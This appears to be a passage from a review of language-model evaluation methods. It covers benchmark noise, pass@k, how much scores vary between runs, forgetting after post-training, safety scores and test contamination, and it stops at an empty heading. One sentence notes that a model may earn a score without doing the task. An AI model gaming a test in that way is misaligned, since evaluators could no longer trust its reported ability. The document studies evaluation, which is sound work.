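Some tests are much better than others at predicting which dataset will work best. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to identify these tests with little compute. They used 30 tests and 465 models, including 120 late checkpoints of just four models.

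They define signal as the gap between the highest and lowest scores among models trained with similar compute, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by the average of those scores. They divide signal by noise to get the signal-to-noise ratio.

Suppose we train five small models, each on a different dataset, and evaluate them on two tests. The third column shows the models' final scores, and the fourth shows one model's scores at its last five checkpoints.

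| Test | Average | Final scores of the five models | Last five checkpoints of one model | Signal | Noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 34 | 30, 32, 33, 35, 40 | 33, 35, 34, 36, 32 | 10/34 = 0.294 | 1.58/34 = 0.047 | 6.3 |
| Vocabulary | 60 | 58, 59, 60, 61, 62 | 60.1, 59.9, 60.0, 60.2, 59.8 | 4/60 = 0.067 | 0.158/60 = 0.0026 | 25 |

The algebra test spreads the models further apart, but a model's score can move by 2 points or more between checkpoints, enough to change the order of several models in the ranking. The vocabulary test has a smaller spread, but its scores barely change between checkpoints, so it is the safer guide. These values aren't comparable with the FineWeb team's ratio, which uses the average score instead of the spread between models.

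Results vary not only between checkpoints but also with the random seed and the order of the data. Measuring those last two effects means training the model again, so Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models of 1 billion parameters to see whether the noise between checkpoints could be used to estimate them. Tests with noisier final checkpoints also tended to vary more with the seed (R² = 0.82) and with the order of the data (R² = 0.86).

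Across the tests they examined, the ratio of signal to noise at small sizes correlated with decision accuracy (R = 0.791), while neither signal nor noise did on its own. They chose their measure of signal from more than 20 candidates because it gave the highest correlation, which may slightly overstate the result. But using the standard deviation of the models' scores instead worked almost as well. The ratio leaves more than a third of the variation in decision accuracy between tests unexplained (R² = 0.63).

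The ratio also helps repair a test. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. The low-ratio subjects may contain worse questions. Other researchers had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 subjects, and ten of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Adding questions was less useful than might be expected. A sample of 1,000 questions from ARC Easy gave better decisions than all of MMLU, which is more than ten times as long.

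Another remedy is to average a model's scores over its last few checkpoints. When the researchers did this for both the small and the large models, decision accuracy on the average of all 30 tests rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. This requires only some extra testing, because the checkpoints already exist.

A test's ratio changes with the size of the model, so a team has to review its choice of tests when the model size changes. Between models of 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, the ratio fell from about 40 to 8 for HellaSwag and rose from 2.3 to 10.2 for the Minerva MATH problems.

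### Replacing accuracy with bits per byte

Small models that can't solve any problem in a test may still differ in how much probability they assign to the correct solutions. Heineman and colleagues therefore replaced each test's usual score with bits per byte, calculated only on the text of the correct answer. In this table, decision accuracy is measured between models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters, and forecast error is for a two-step scaling law applied to a model of 13 billion. Each cell gives the result for the usual score, then for bits per byte.

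| Test | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 1.2, 7.0 | 46.0%, 76.7% | 38.6%, 5.9% |
| Minerva MATH (competition problems) | 1.9, 88.6 | 51.0%, 90.0% | 11.9%, 1.9% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0, 41.8 | 68.3%, 95.3% | 23.6%, 1.0% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a scene) | 11.8, 14.9 | 74.3%, 95.3% | 1.4%, 1.0% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2, 8.8 | 73.3%, 72.7% | 0.5%, 1.3% |
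| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 23.8, 29.0 | 59.7%, 61.7% | 7.6%, 27.8% |
| Jeopardy (quiz questions) | 20.2, 22.6 | 82.0%, 83.0% | 3.5%, 18.6% |

Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the 30 tests, and forecast error fell on 73%. The gains were largest in mathematics and programming, where small models almost always fail. With ordinary scoring, using GSM8K to pick the better dataset was slightly less accurate than chance.

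PIQA is an exception for decision accuracy, but it drops by only two of the 300 pairs. SQuAD and Jeopardy are more serious exceptions because their forecast errors became several times larger. This comparison is rough because the errors are percentages of the true value, and 5% of an accuracy isn't the same as 5% of a number of bits. Still, a team that relies on forecasts should check each test separately before switching.

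The 76.7% decision accuracy for GSM8K measures how well bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in large ones, because the formula applies the same score to both sizes. Most teams, however, want to know which large model will solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues tested this by using the probability of the correct answer in small models to predict the accuracy of large ones. On two programming tests, decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80%. On GSM8K and Minerva MATH, it stayed near chance and exceeded 80% only when they scored the large models by probability too. One likely reason is that the large models, which have 1 billion parameters, solve so few of these problems that their ranking by accuracy is mostly noise.

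Scores based on probability work well for comparing models that differ only in their data, but they can fail when the models differ in other ways. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models from different families by their loss on written solutions and compared that ranking with the models' ranking by accuracy. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, so on the second test loss predicted the order no better than guessing.

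### Predictions from even smaller models

Testers can measure more than the probability of the correct answer while a model processes a worked solution. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) combined ten measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens, giving 80 candidates. The best candidate for choosing between datasets checked whether the next token of the solution was among the model's five most probable tokens and gave common tokens more weight. A single pass through the solution is enough because the model doesn't have to generate an answer.

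On the DataDecide models, this measure reached a decision accuracy above 85% using models of only 4 million parameters, or about 1/100,000 of the target run's compute. Ranking the datasets by ordinary test scores needed roughly 10,000 times more compute to do as well. The new measure also beat rBridge, the method from *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025), at almost every level of compute. rBridge weights each token by the probability that a stronger model gave it, while the new measure needs only the text of the solution, which a person could write.

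Patel and colleagues picked the best of their 80 candidates after seeing the results, so 85% is probably somewhat optimistic for a new set of datasets. A different measure worked best when they ranked finished models from several families. They had to use the same ten multiple-choice tests as DataDecide because they knew of no comparable collection of models for harder reasoning tasks.

### When the learning rate changes the winner

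All these comparisons use the same training settings for every dataset. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this can pick the wrong dataset, because a team that trains a large model will tune the settings to the dataset it has chosen. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. The researchers compared a public dataset called DCLM with a version that had more of its repeated text removed. A small model did better when trained on the original at one common learning rate, but better when trained on the version with less repetition at a slightly higher rate.

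A single training step shows how this can happen. The step changes the loss on unseen text by approximately

−aη + bη²

where η is the learning rate, a measures how well the training data points the model in a useful direction, and b measures the effect of overshooting. Suppose a is 4 and b is 10 for dataset P, while a is 3 and b is 2 for dataset Q. At a learning rate of 0.01, P lowers the loss by 0.039 and Q by 0.030. At 0.2, P lowers it by 0.40 and Q by 0.52, so the winner changes.

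They recommend training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the first term dominates. To test this, they ranked 23 datasets using small models and compared that ranking with one from larger models whose settings they had tuned for each dataset. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates and above 0.92 when they used low ones. The correlation also improved on most of the individual tests and types of text they checked.

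This is a fair criticism of DataDecide, which set the learning rate by model size and did not adjust it for the dataset. Its 80% figure therefore measures how well small models predict large models trained by the same formula, and a team that tunes its large run might find that the datasets rank differently. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested the remedy only on runs that used each piece of text once, whereas many developers repeat their best data.

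### How the Olmo 3 team built its tests

The Olmo 3 team applied much of this research when it built OlmoBaseEval, a collection of 43 tests for making decisions about base models. The team's data experiments used models of up to 1 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens.

The team first grouped the tests. A change to the training data usually aims at a broad ability such as programming, so an average over several programming tests is more informative than any one of them. The team collected 23,000 scores from 70 existing models and used a clustering algorithm to group tests that ranked the models similarly. It then moved a few tests by hand so that each group had a consistent format. The final groups cover science questions, other multiple-choice questions, questions with written answers, mathematics, programming, and filling gaps in code.

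Next, the team built separate suites for small and large models. The Easy suite uses bits per byte on correct answers and guides experiments with small models. The Main suite uses ordinary scores and guides decisions about the full-size run and the stage of training that follows it. The team chose the tests by looking at how scores changed across models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations. Scores on the Easy suite improved with compute even among the small models, and the Main suite still left room for improvement among the large ones. This shows that the Easy suite can detect progress, but not that it picks the right dataset. Magnusson and colleagues' findings give reason for caution about this, particularly for mathematics.

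Finally, the team reduced noise in its evaluations. It calculated signal-to-noise ratios from the last 50 checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and from ten outside models trained with similar compute. It dropped BoolQ because models tended to swing between answering mostly yes and mostly no. It kept CruxEval, which asks for the output of a piece of code or an input that would produce a given output, but left it out of the programming average because its noise would have dominated that average. The team replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full tests when available, and let the model make more attempts at each problem on some programming tasks. It also kept four tests out of its development decisions.

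### Evidence above one billion parameters

The largest models in DataDecide and in the learning-rate experiments have 1 billion parameters. More recent work has mostly made the small models smaller. *Olmix* (2026), a study of how to mix data from different sources, found that mixtures ranked in much the same order with 30-million-parameter models as with 1-billion-parameter models (a Spearman correlation of about 0.90 on average bits per byte). That is encouraging for teams with little compute, but companies train models far larger than 1 billion parameters, and a dataset's strengths might only show at those sizes.

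The compute required explains much of the gap. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, training a 7-billion-parameter model takes 49 times the compute of training a 1-billion-parameter model, and a proper test of decision accuracy requires training the larger model on every dataset, including the bad ones. Large companies may have made such comparisons privately.

Two studies from 2026 offer partial evidence at larger sizes. In *MergeMix*, researchers chose a data mixture for a late stage of pretraining by experimenting on an 8-billion-parameter model, then used it unchanged for a 16-billion-parameter model. The larger model did better with this mixture than with one tuned by hand. However, this comparison covers only two mixtures, and the target model was only twice as large as the test model.

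*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares several post-training recipes at 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Among the five best recipes at the larger size, seven of the ten pairs ranked in the same order at the smaller size. One of the three mismatches hardly matters, because it is between the two best recipes, which scored 51.92 and 51.90 at 7 billion parameters. The other two involve a recipe that ranked third at the smaller size and fifth at the larger. The researchers conclude that small models are good for finding promising recipes, but that a team should confirm its choice on a larger model before relying on it.

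## Checking whether post-training improved the model

Developers use post-training to make a base model follow instructions, reason through hard problems, use tools and refuse harmful requests. Much of this training changes how the model uses what it learned in pretraining. A base model may solve a maths problem only once in ten attempts, or give the right answer in the middle of rambling text.

Post-training can change a model in several ways at once. The model may succeed more often on problems it could already solve, or solve problems it never solved before. It may also get worse at something the training didn't cover. An average score on one test can't separate these changes.

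### Reliability and coverage

Ordinary accuracy (pass@1) measures reliability, while pass@k with a large k measures coverage, the share of problems the model can solve within k attempts.

The obvious way to measure pass@5 is to let the model attempt each problem five times and see whether any attempt succeeds, but one lucky attempt can then change the result. Testers usually collect more attempts than they need and compute, for each problem,

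pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of attempts and c the number of correct ones. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those picks that contain only wrong answers. The fraction is therefore the chance that k randomly picked attempts all fail. The score for the whole test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a test has two problems, and the model attempts each of them ten times before and after post-training.

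| | Problem A | Problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 of 10 correct | 2 of 10 correct | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| After | 10 of 10 correct | 0 of 10 correct | 0.50 | 0.50 |

There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten attempts at a problem. Before training, 56 of them contain no correct answer, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. After training, the model always solves A and never solves B, so accuracy and pass@5 are both 0.50. Accuracy has more than doubled, but pass@5 has fallen because the model no longer solves a problem it sometimes solved before.

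Which version is better depends on the use. A programmer who can run tests on each attempt might prefer the earlier model, since five attempts will usually include one that works. But most users want one good answer. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa et al., 2026) points out that repeated attempts take time and money, and that many tasks have no reliable checker to pick out the correct answer.

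A count of zero also doesn't prove that the model can't solve a problem. If its true success rate is 5%, it will fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time.

### How reinforcement learning could have this effect

For mathematics and programming, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer or runs the code. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts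 less probable.

If all eight attempts fail, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this as a reason why standard reinforcement learning may be unable to go beyond the base model, because the problems that most need a new approach produce no successful attempt to learn from. Training also concentrates probability on approaches that have worked, so a rare approach needed for another problem may disappear.

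Some developers instead train directly for pass@k, which can cause the opposite problem, where pass@k rises while pass@1 falls. Barakat and colleagues show that training for pass@k multiplies each problem's influence by k(1 − p)^(k − 1), where p is the model's current success rate on the problem. With k = 5, a problem that the model solves 10% of the time gets a weight of 3.28, and one that it solves 90% of the time gets 0.0005. On any single problem, a change that raises pass@5 also raises pass@1. But all problems share the model's parameters, so progress on hard problems can make the model worse at easy ones, and the easy ones get so little weight that training does little to prevent this.

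### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds.

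One experiment followed a 7-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it trained on 2,000 competition problems. The researchers kept another 821 problems for testing.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
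| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps seem worthwhile, since accuracy on new problems more than doubles and coverage barely changes. The last 300 steps add only 3.2 points of accuracy on new problems and lower coverage by 4.4 points.

The researchers also compared which problems each model solved. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it new ways of reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the whole pass@k curve.

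With so many attempts, a model can reach a correct answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that made 1,024 random guesses per problem would solve about 64% of the problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that the base model had solved. Leaving out one ambiguous case, five of six problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

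Their evidence for narrower coverage is less consistent than their conclusion suggests. When they compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, every trained model scored slightly above the base model's 96.2% at pass@256 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. One of them, Reinforce++, also slightly beat the base model on both the training problems and the new ones. Their evidence that coverage does not grow much is therefore stronger than their evidence that it shrinks.

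Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, reached a different result by starting with much weaker models. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning directly to intermediate checkpoints. At a checkpoint that had seen only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18% and also raised pass@32 substantially. When they first trained a checkpoint on worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning), reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They infer that the fine-tuning limits exploration because the model has already seen solutions to the same questions.

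That explanation doesn't fit all of the earlier evidence. In their mathematics experiments, Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, without fine-tuning them first, and coverage still didn't grow. The results may conflict because Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, when a base model may not yet have caught up, and because their early checkpoints could solve so little that they had far more room to improve. Their gains were also weaker on the harder MATH problems. Some runs from the earliest checkpoints didn't improve at all, and the headline results exclude those runs.

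In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined what reinforcement learning changes within an answer. They ran a 4-billion-parameter base model and its trained version on 120 AIME problems and compared the two models' most probable tokens at each step. If the tokens differed, they used the trained model's token, and otherwise they let the base model continue. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, but the mixture scored 18.4% at pass@1, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the trained one. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%.

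This suggests that the base model can do most of the work if it is steered at a few points. Even making it begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised its score to 13.2%. But the later choices mattered more, and the base model could not make them itself. When the researchers used the base model's own most probable token at the points of disagreement, the score reached only 14.7%. Reinforcement learning had therefore taught the model something about which step to take next, even if the base model could write all the steps.

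Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts is of little use without an automatic checker, so raising its success rate to one in two would feel like a new ability to the user. The evidence is mixed on whether training produces solutions that the base model would practically never find. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the ProRL project reported that coverage grew on some difficult tasks and plateaued on others. On balance, the evidence suggests that standard training mainly makes an already fairly capable base model more reliable. These experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the much larger training runs at leading companies.

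### What pass@k misses

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which depends only on p and k. A model that uses five methods to solve the problem therefore gets the same score as one that repeats a single method, if both succeed equally often. Researchers nevertheless often treat a high pass@k as evidence that training has preserved the variety of a model's solutions.

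In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They trained three copies with GRPO and fine-tuned three others on the shortest correct answer among eight of the model's own attempts.

| Measure on GSM8K | GRPO | Fine-tuning on own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| Pass@8 | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| Pass@32 | 96.9% | 97.2% |
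| Change in number of different answers per problem | −1.30 | +0.56 |
| Distinct three-word sequences in correct solutions | 0.436 | 0.512 |

One method increased variety and the other reduced it, but their pass@8 and pass@32 scores did not distinguish them. Part of the difference in the number of answers arises because a more accurate model gives fewer wrong ones. The last row avoids this problem by counting only correct solutions, and the GRPO models' solutions were still about 15% less varied. However, variety of wording isn't quite the same as variety of method, because two solutions can describe the same algebra in different words.

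Rath and colleagues also ran the original model on 100 of the harder MATH problems. GRPO beat fine-tuning there with one or two attempts, but the original model scored at least as well as either. Fine-tuning had made the model worse by about 3 points with up to four attempts, and the GRPO models were statistically indistinguishable from the original. GRPO did improve the model on easier problems, by about 5 points on GSM8K. Comparing two trained models shows which one scored higher, but only a comparison with the original model shows whether training improved either of them.

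### How much scores vary between runs

Even a simple comparison of pass@1 before and after training can mislead when the test is small. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine reasoning models 20 times each on popular mathematics tests, changing only the random seed, which controls the randomness in how a model picks tokens. Scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points between seeds on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, and AMC 2023, which has 40. One extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC.

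They recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 7 points, so a gain of 6 points is weak evidence of improvement. With ten runs of each model, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points. More runs don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 30 questions.

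Other details of the testing affected the scores too. Changing the temperature moved them by up to 15 points, and running one model on different computers changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. Cutting off long answers lowered scores, as did leaving out the prompt format that a model had learned in training. A developer who tests the new model under good conditions and copies the old model's score from someone else's paper can easily mistake a difference in testing for an improvement in the model.

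Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under the same conditions, running the small tests ten times and the larger ones three times. The models in the first four rows below started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had made by distillation. Those in the last two rows started from 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024, before and after | AIME 2025, before and after | Verdict |
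|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | 28.7%, 28.9% | 22.3%, 21.3% | No significant gain |
| STILL-3 | Reinforcement learning | 28.7%, 34.7% | 22.3%, 24.0% | No significant gain |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 28.7%, 36.3% | 22.3%, 27.0% | Modest gain |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 28.7%, 37.0% | 22.3%, 30.3% | Significant gain |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Reinforcement learning on a base model | 3.3%, 19.7% | 0.0%, 15.7% | Significant gain |
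| OpenThinker | Fine-tuning on worked solutions | 12.3%, 30.5% | 7.3%, 26.0% | Significant gain |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but retesting found no significant gain in those models or in Light-R1, which started from a 7-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning on base models consistently helped, particularly on the larger tests, and fine-tuning on solutions from stronger models helped most reliably. All the retested models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so the results are more useful as a guide to checking claimed gains than as evidence of how well reinforcement learning works in larger models.

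The same data are relevant to the dispute over coverage. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent fall in pass@5 or pass@10 and took this as evidence against a loss of variety. But ten attempts are too few to test what Yue and colleagues claim, and some of the results favor their claim. DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model on AIME 2024 shrank from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.2 with ten. S1.1, a model fine-tuned on worked solutions, increased its lead from 5.7 points to 13.5.

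To find out whether a training method would work again, a team has to repeat the training with different seeds, because running the finished model many times doesn't show this. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, where the variation between training seeds exceeded the effect of every change to the data or method. The researchers estimated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs per method, and confirming one of 3.2 points would take about 40. Few teams could afford that many runs. But results can vary much less between seeds in other settings. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning for programming, the standard deviation between three training seeds was at most 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 to 1.0 for a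 7-billion-parameter one. A team therefore has to measure the variation in its own setting, and even two or three repeats will show whether a 2-point gain deserves attention.

### Regression checks

Evaluators use regression checks to find what post-training made worse. The simplest way is to rerun old tests and see whether the average scores fell, but an average can stay the same while many individual answers change. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that this matters especially for knowledge, because learning one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another. They compare the answers question by question and count how many went from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

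Guessing produces some of these changes, so they subtract an estimate of its effect. Suppose a model scores 70% on 1,000 four-option questions both before and after training, while 80 answers went from right to wrong and 80 from wrong to right. If the model guesses whenever it doesn't know, wrong guesses should outnumber lucky ones by three to one. The 30% of wrong answers therefore imply that another 10% were lucky. The chance that a lucky answer before training becomes a wrong one afterwards is

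0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03

Subtracting this from the observed 8% leaves 5% of the questions as an estimate of real forgetting, which the unchanged average had hidden. The correction assumes that guesses before and after training are unrelated, so it subtracts too much when a model repeats the same guess, as real models often do. It also ignores changes from random sampling on questions that the model half knows. A tester can estimate those changes by running the same model twice and counting how many answers differ.

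Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting across almost 30 combinations of model and training, less than earlier research had suggested. Training a model to follow instructions caused the most noticeable losses on questions about culture and general knowledge, but improved its mathematics. Larger models tended to forget less. Some apparent forgetting was a change in how the model answered. A model specialised in programming might answer a question about a US president and then continue with code, making its answer hard for the scoring software to extract.

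Researchers disagree about whether supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score on six tests unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. Harmon and colleagues found similar amounts of forgetting from both methods. *CapTrack* (2026), which tested models adapted to law and medicine, found the most forgetting after fine-tuning on instructions, as Bansal and colleagues' results would suggest. Robustness and default behaviour declined most, and a test limited to factual questions would miss those declines.

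A later stage of training can also damage a model by overwriting what it learned in an earlier one. *ACLArena* (2026) followed a model through four stages, each aimed at a different skill. The table gives its scores after each stage.

| Skill tested | After mathematics | After search | After online shopping | After instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.8 | 23.3 | 6.0 | 10.2 |
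| Search | | 45.2 | 14.6 | 33.5 |
| Online shopping | | | 34.0 | 29.6 |

Testing after every stage shows that the training on online shopping caused most of the loss in mathematical ability, and that the last stage recovered some of it. A team that tested only the final model would see that it was weak at mathematics and might blame the last stage.

Developers can look for regressions during a single reinforcement learning run, because the software already records how often the model solves each training problem. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) reports that one model's accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, while the number of problems it had once solved and now got wrong kept rising. When problems that the model had solved in all 16 attempts came up again, about 21% of the checks included at least one wrong answer. Not all of these errors are due to forgetting, because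 a model that solves a problem 95% of the time has a 44% chance of getting 16 attempts in a row right, and will probably make at least one mistake in the next 16.

### Reading safety scores alongside ability

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests even when the training data is harmless, so many regression checks include safety questions. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that the results of these checks can be interpreted only alongside measurements of what the model can still do. They fine-tuned four chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on harmless data, asked them 1,840 unsafe questions, and used another model, Llama Guard, to judge whether the responses were harmful.

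| Model and training data | Method | Accuracy on the task, before and after | Responses judged harmful, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, science questions (ARC) | Ordinary | 78.2%, 86.9% | 27.0%, 48.7% |
| Qwen 4B, word problems (GSM8K) | Ordinary | 57.7%, 72.8% | 27.0%, 8.5% |
| Llama 8B, word problems | Ordinary | 45.9%, 68.5% | 5.1%, 6.9% |
| Llama 8B, word problems | SafeLoRA, safest version | 45.9%, 49.7% | 5.1%, 2.5% |
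| Llama 8B, word problems | SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 45.9%, 67.8% | 5.1%, 3.2% |

The apparently serious loss of safety in the first row reflects, at least partly, a loss of the model's ability to write a normal reply. The ARC training data consisted of multiple-choice questions with single-letter answers, and the researchers found that a model trained on it often answered unsafe questions with a single letter too. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless responses unsafe.

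The comparison also matters when choosing a remedy, as the last two rows show. They cover two versions of SafeLoRA, which preserves a model's safety training by adjusting the changes made by fine-tuning. A team that looked only at harmful responses would choose the safer version and lose most of the accuracy it had trained for. The other version keeps nearly all of that accuracy and still produces fewer harmful responses than the original model.

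Whether a model appears to have improved can also depend on the safety test. After training on word problems, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than the original on one set of unsafe questions and less safe on another. Judges also disagreed, because some count any answer other than a refusal as a failure, while others accept a harmless explanation. For the smallest model, the two kinds of judge sometimes showed opposite trends.

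Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of the responses, which is high when a separate language model gives the text a low probability. This helps to flag gibberish, but a fluent reply can still miss the point, so it is sensible to read a sample of the responses too. The researchers also suggest rewriting the safety questions in the format in which the model will be used. For example, if a model will only answer multiple-choice questions, asking it for an essay would not reveal whether it picks harmful options.

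## Higher scores without better ability

Even when repeated tests show that a gain is larger than the noise between random seeds, the model's ability may not have improved. The training data may have included test questions. The model may have been trained on questions in the test's format, or its developers may have tried many methods and kept the one that scored best on the test. The model may also have found a way to earn the score without doing the task.

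### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is usually accidental. Developers collect much of their training data from the web, where people also post benchmarks and their solutions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, lists several public datasets that overlap with well-known tests. For example, NuminaMath overlaps with the MATH problems, and Evol-CodeAlpaca overlaps with the programming test HumanEval.

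The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks taken from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its changes. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, and developers widely used it to show progress in programming. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

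One is that many of the hidden tests are faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required a function name that was not in the task description. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model working only from the task descriptions would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

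The other reason is contamination, which OpenAI first noticed when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning referred to the later software release that had introduced it. To see how common this was, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the tasks and their solutions and had it question three models over 15 turns: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answers away. All three models sometimes reproduced the original repair or the task's exact wording, and Gemini did so from a task's ID alone. This is strong evidence that the models were trained on some of the material, but it doesn't show how many points they gained from it.

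OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, because the same questioning had found fewer and milder cases there. It later withdrew that advice too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

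Developers can search their own training data for contamination. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and items with the same meaning. Searching only for identical text misses paraphrased test questions, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes.

Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they rely on indirect signs of contamination. *Task Contamination* (2023) compared each model's results on datasets released before and after its training data was collected. The models did better on the older datasets, and a separate check found that the newer ones were no harder. Testers can also change the numbers or wording of known questions and see whether scores drop. A drop suggests contamination, but it can also mean that the model is sensitive to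 small changes.

Statistical detectors use a model's outputs to estimate whether it trained on a particular question. Researchers often grade them by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random question the model trained on above a random one it didn't, so guessing gives 50%. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a 3-billion-parameter model on competition problems from a benchmark. One detector initially reached an AUROC of 91.5%. After the model went through 280 steps of reinforcement learning, the detector did little better than guessing, while the model's scores had risen further. If such a detector finds no contamination in a model that has been through reinforcement learning, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model is uncontaminated.

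### Practice on the format

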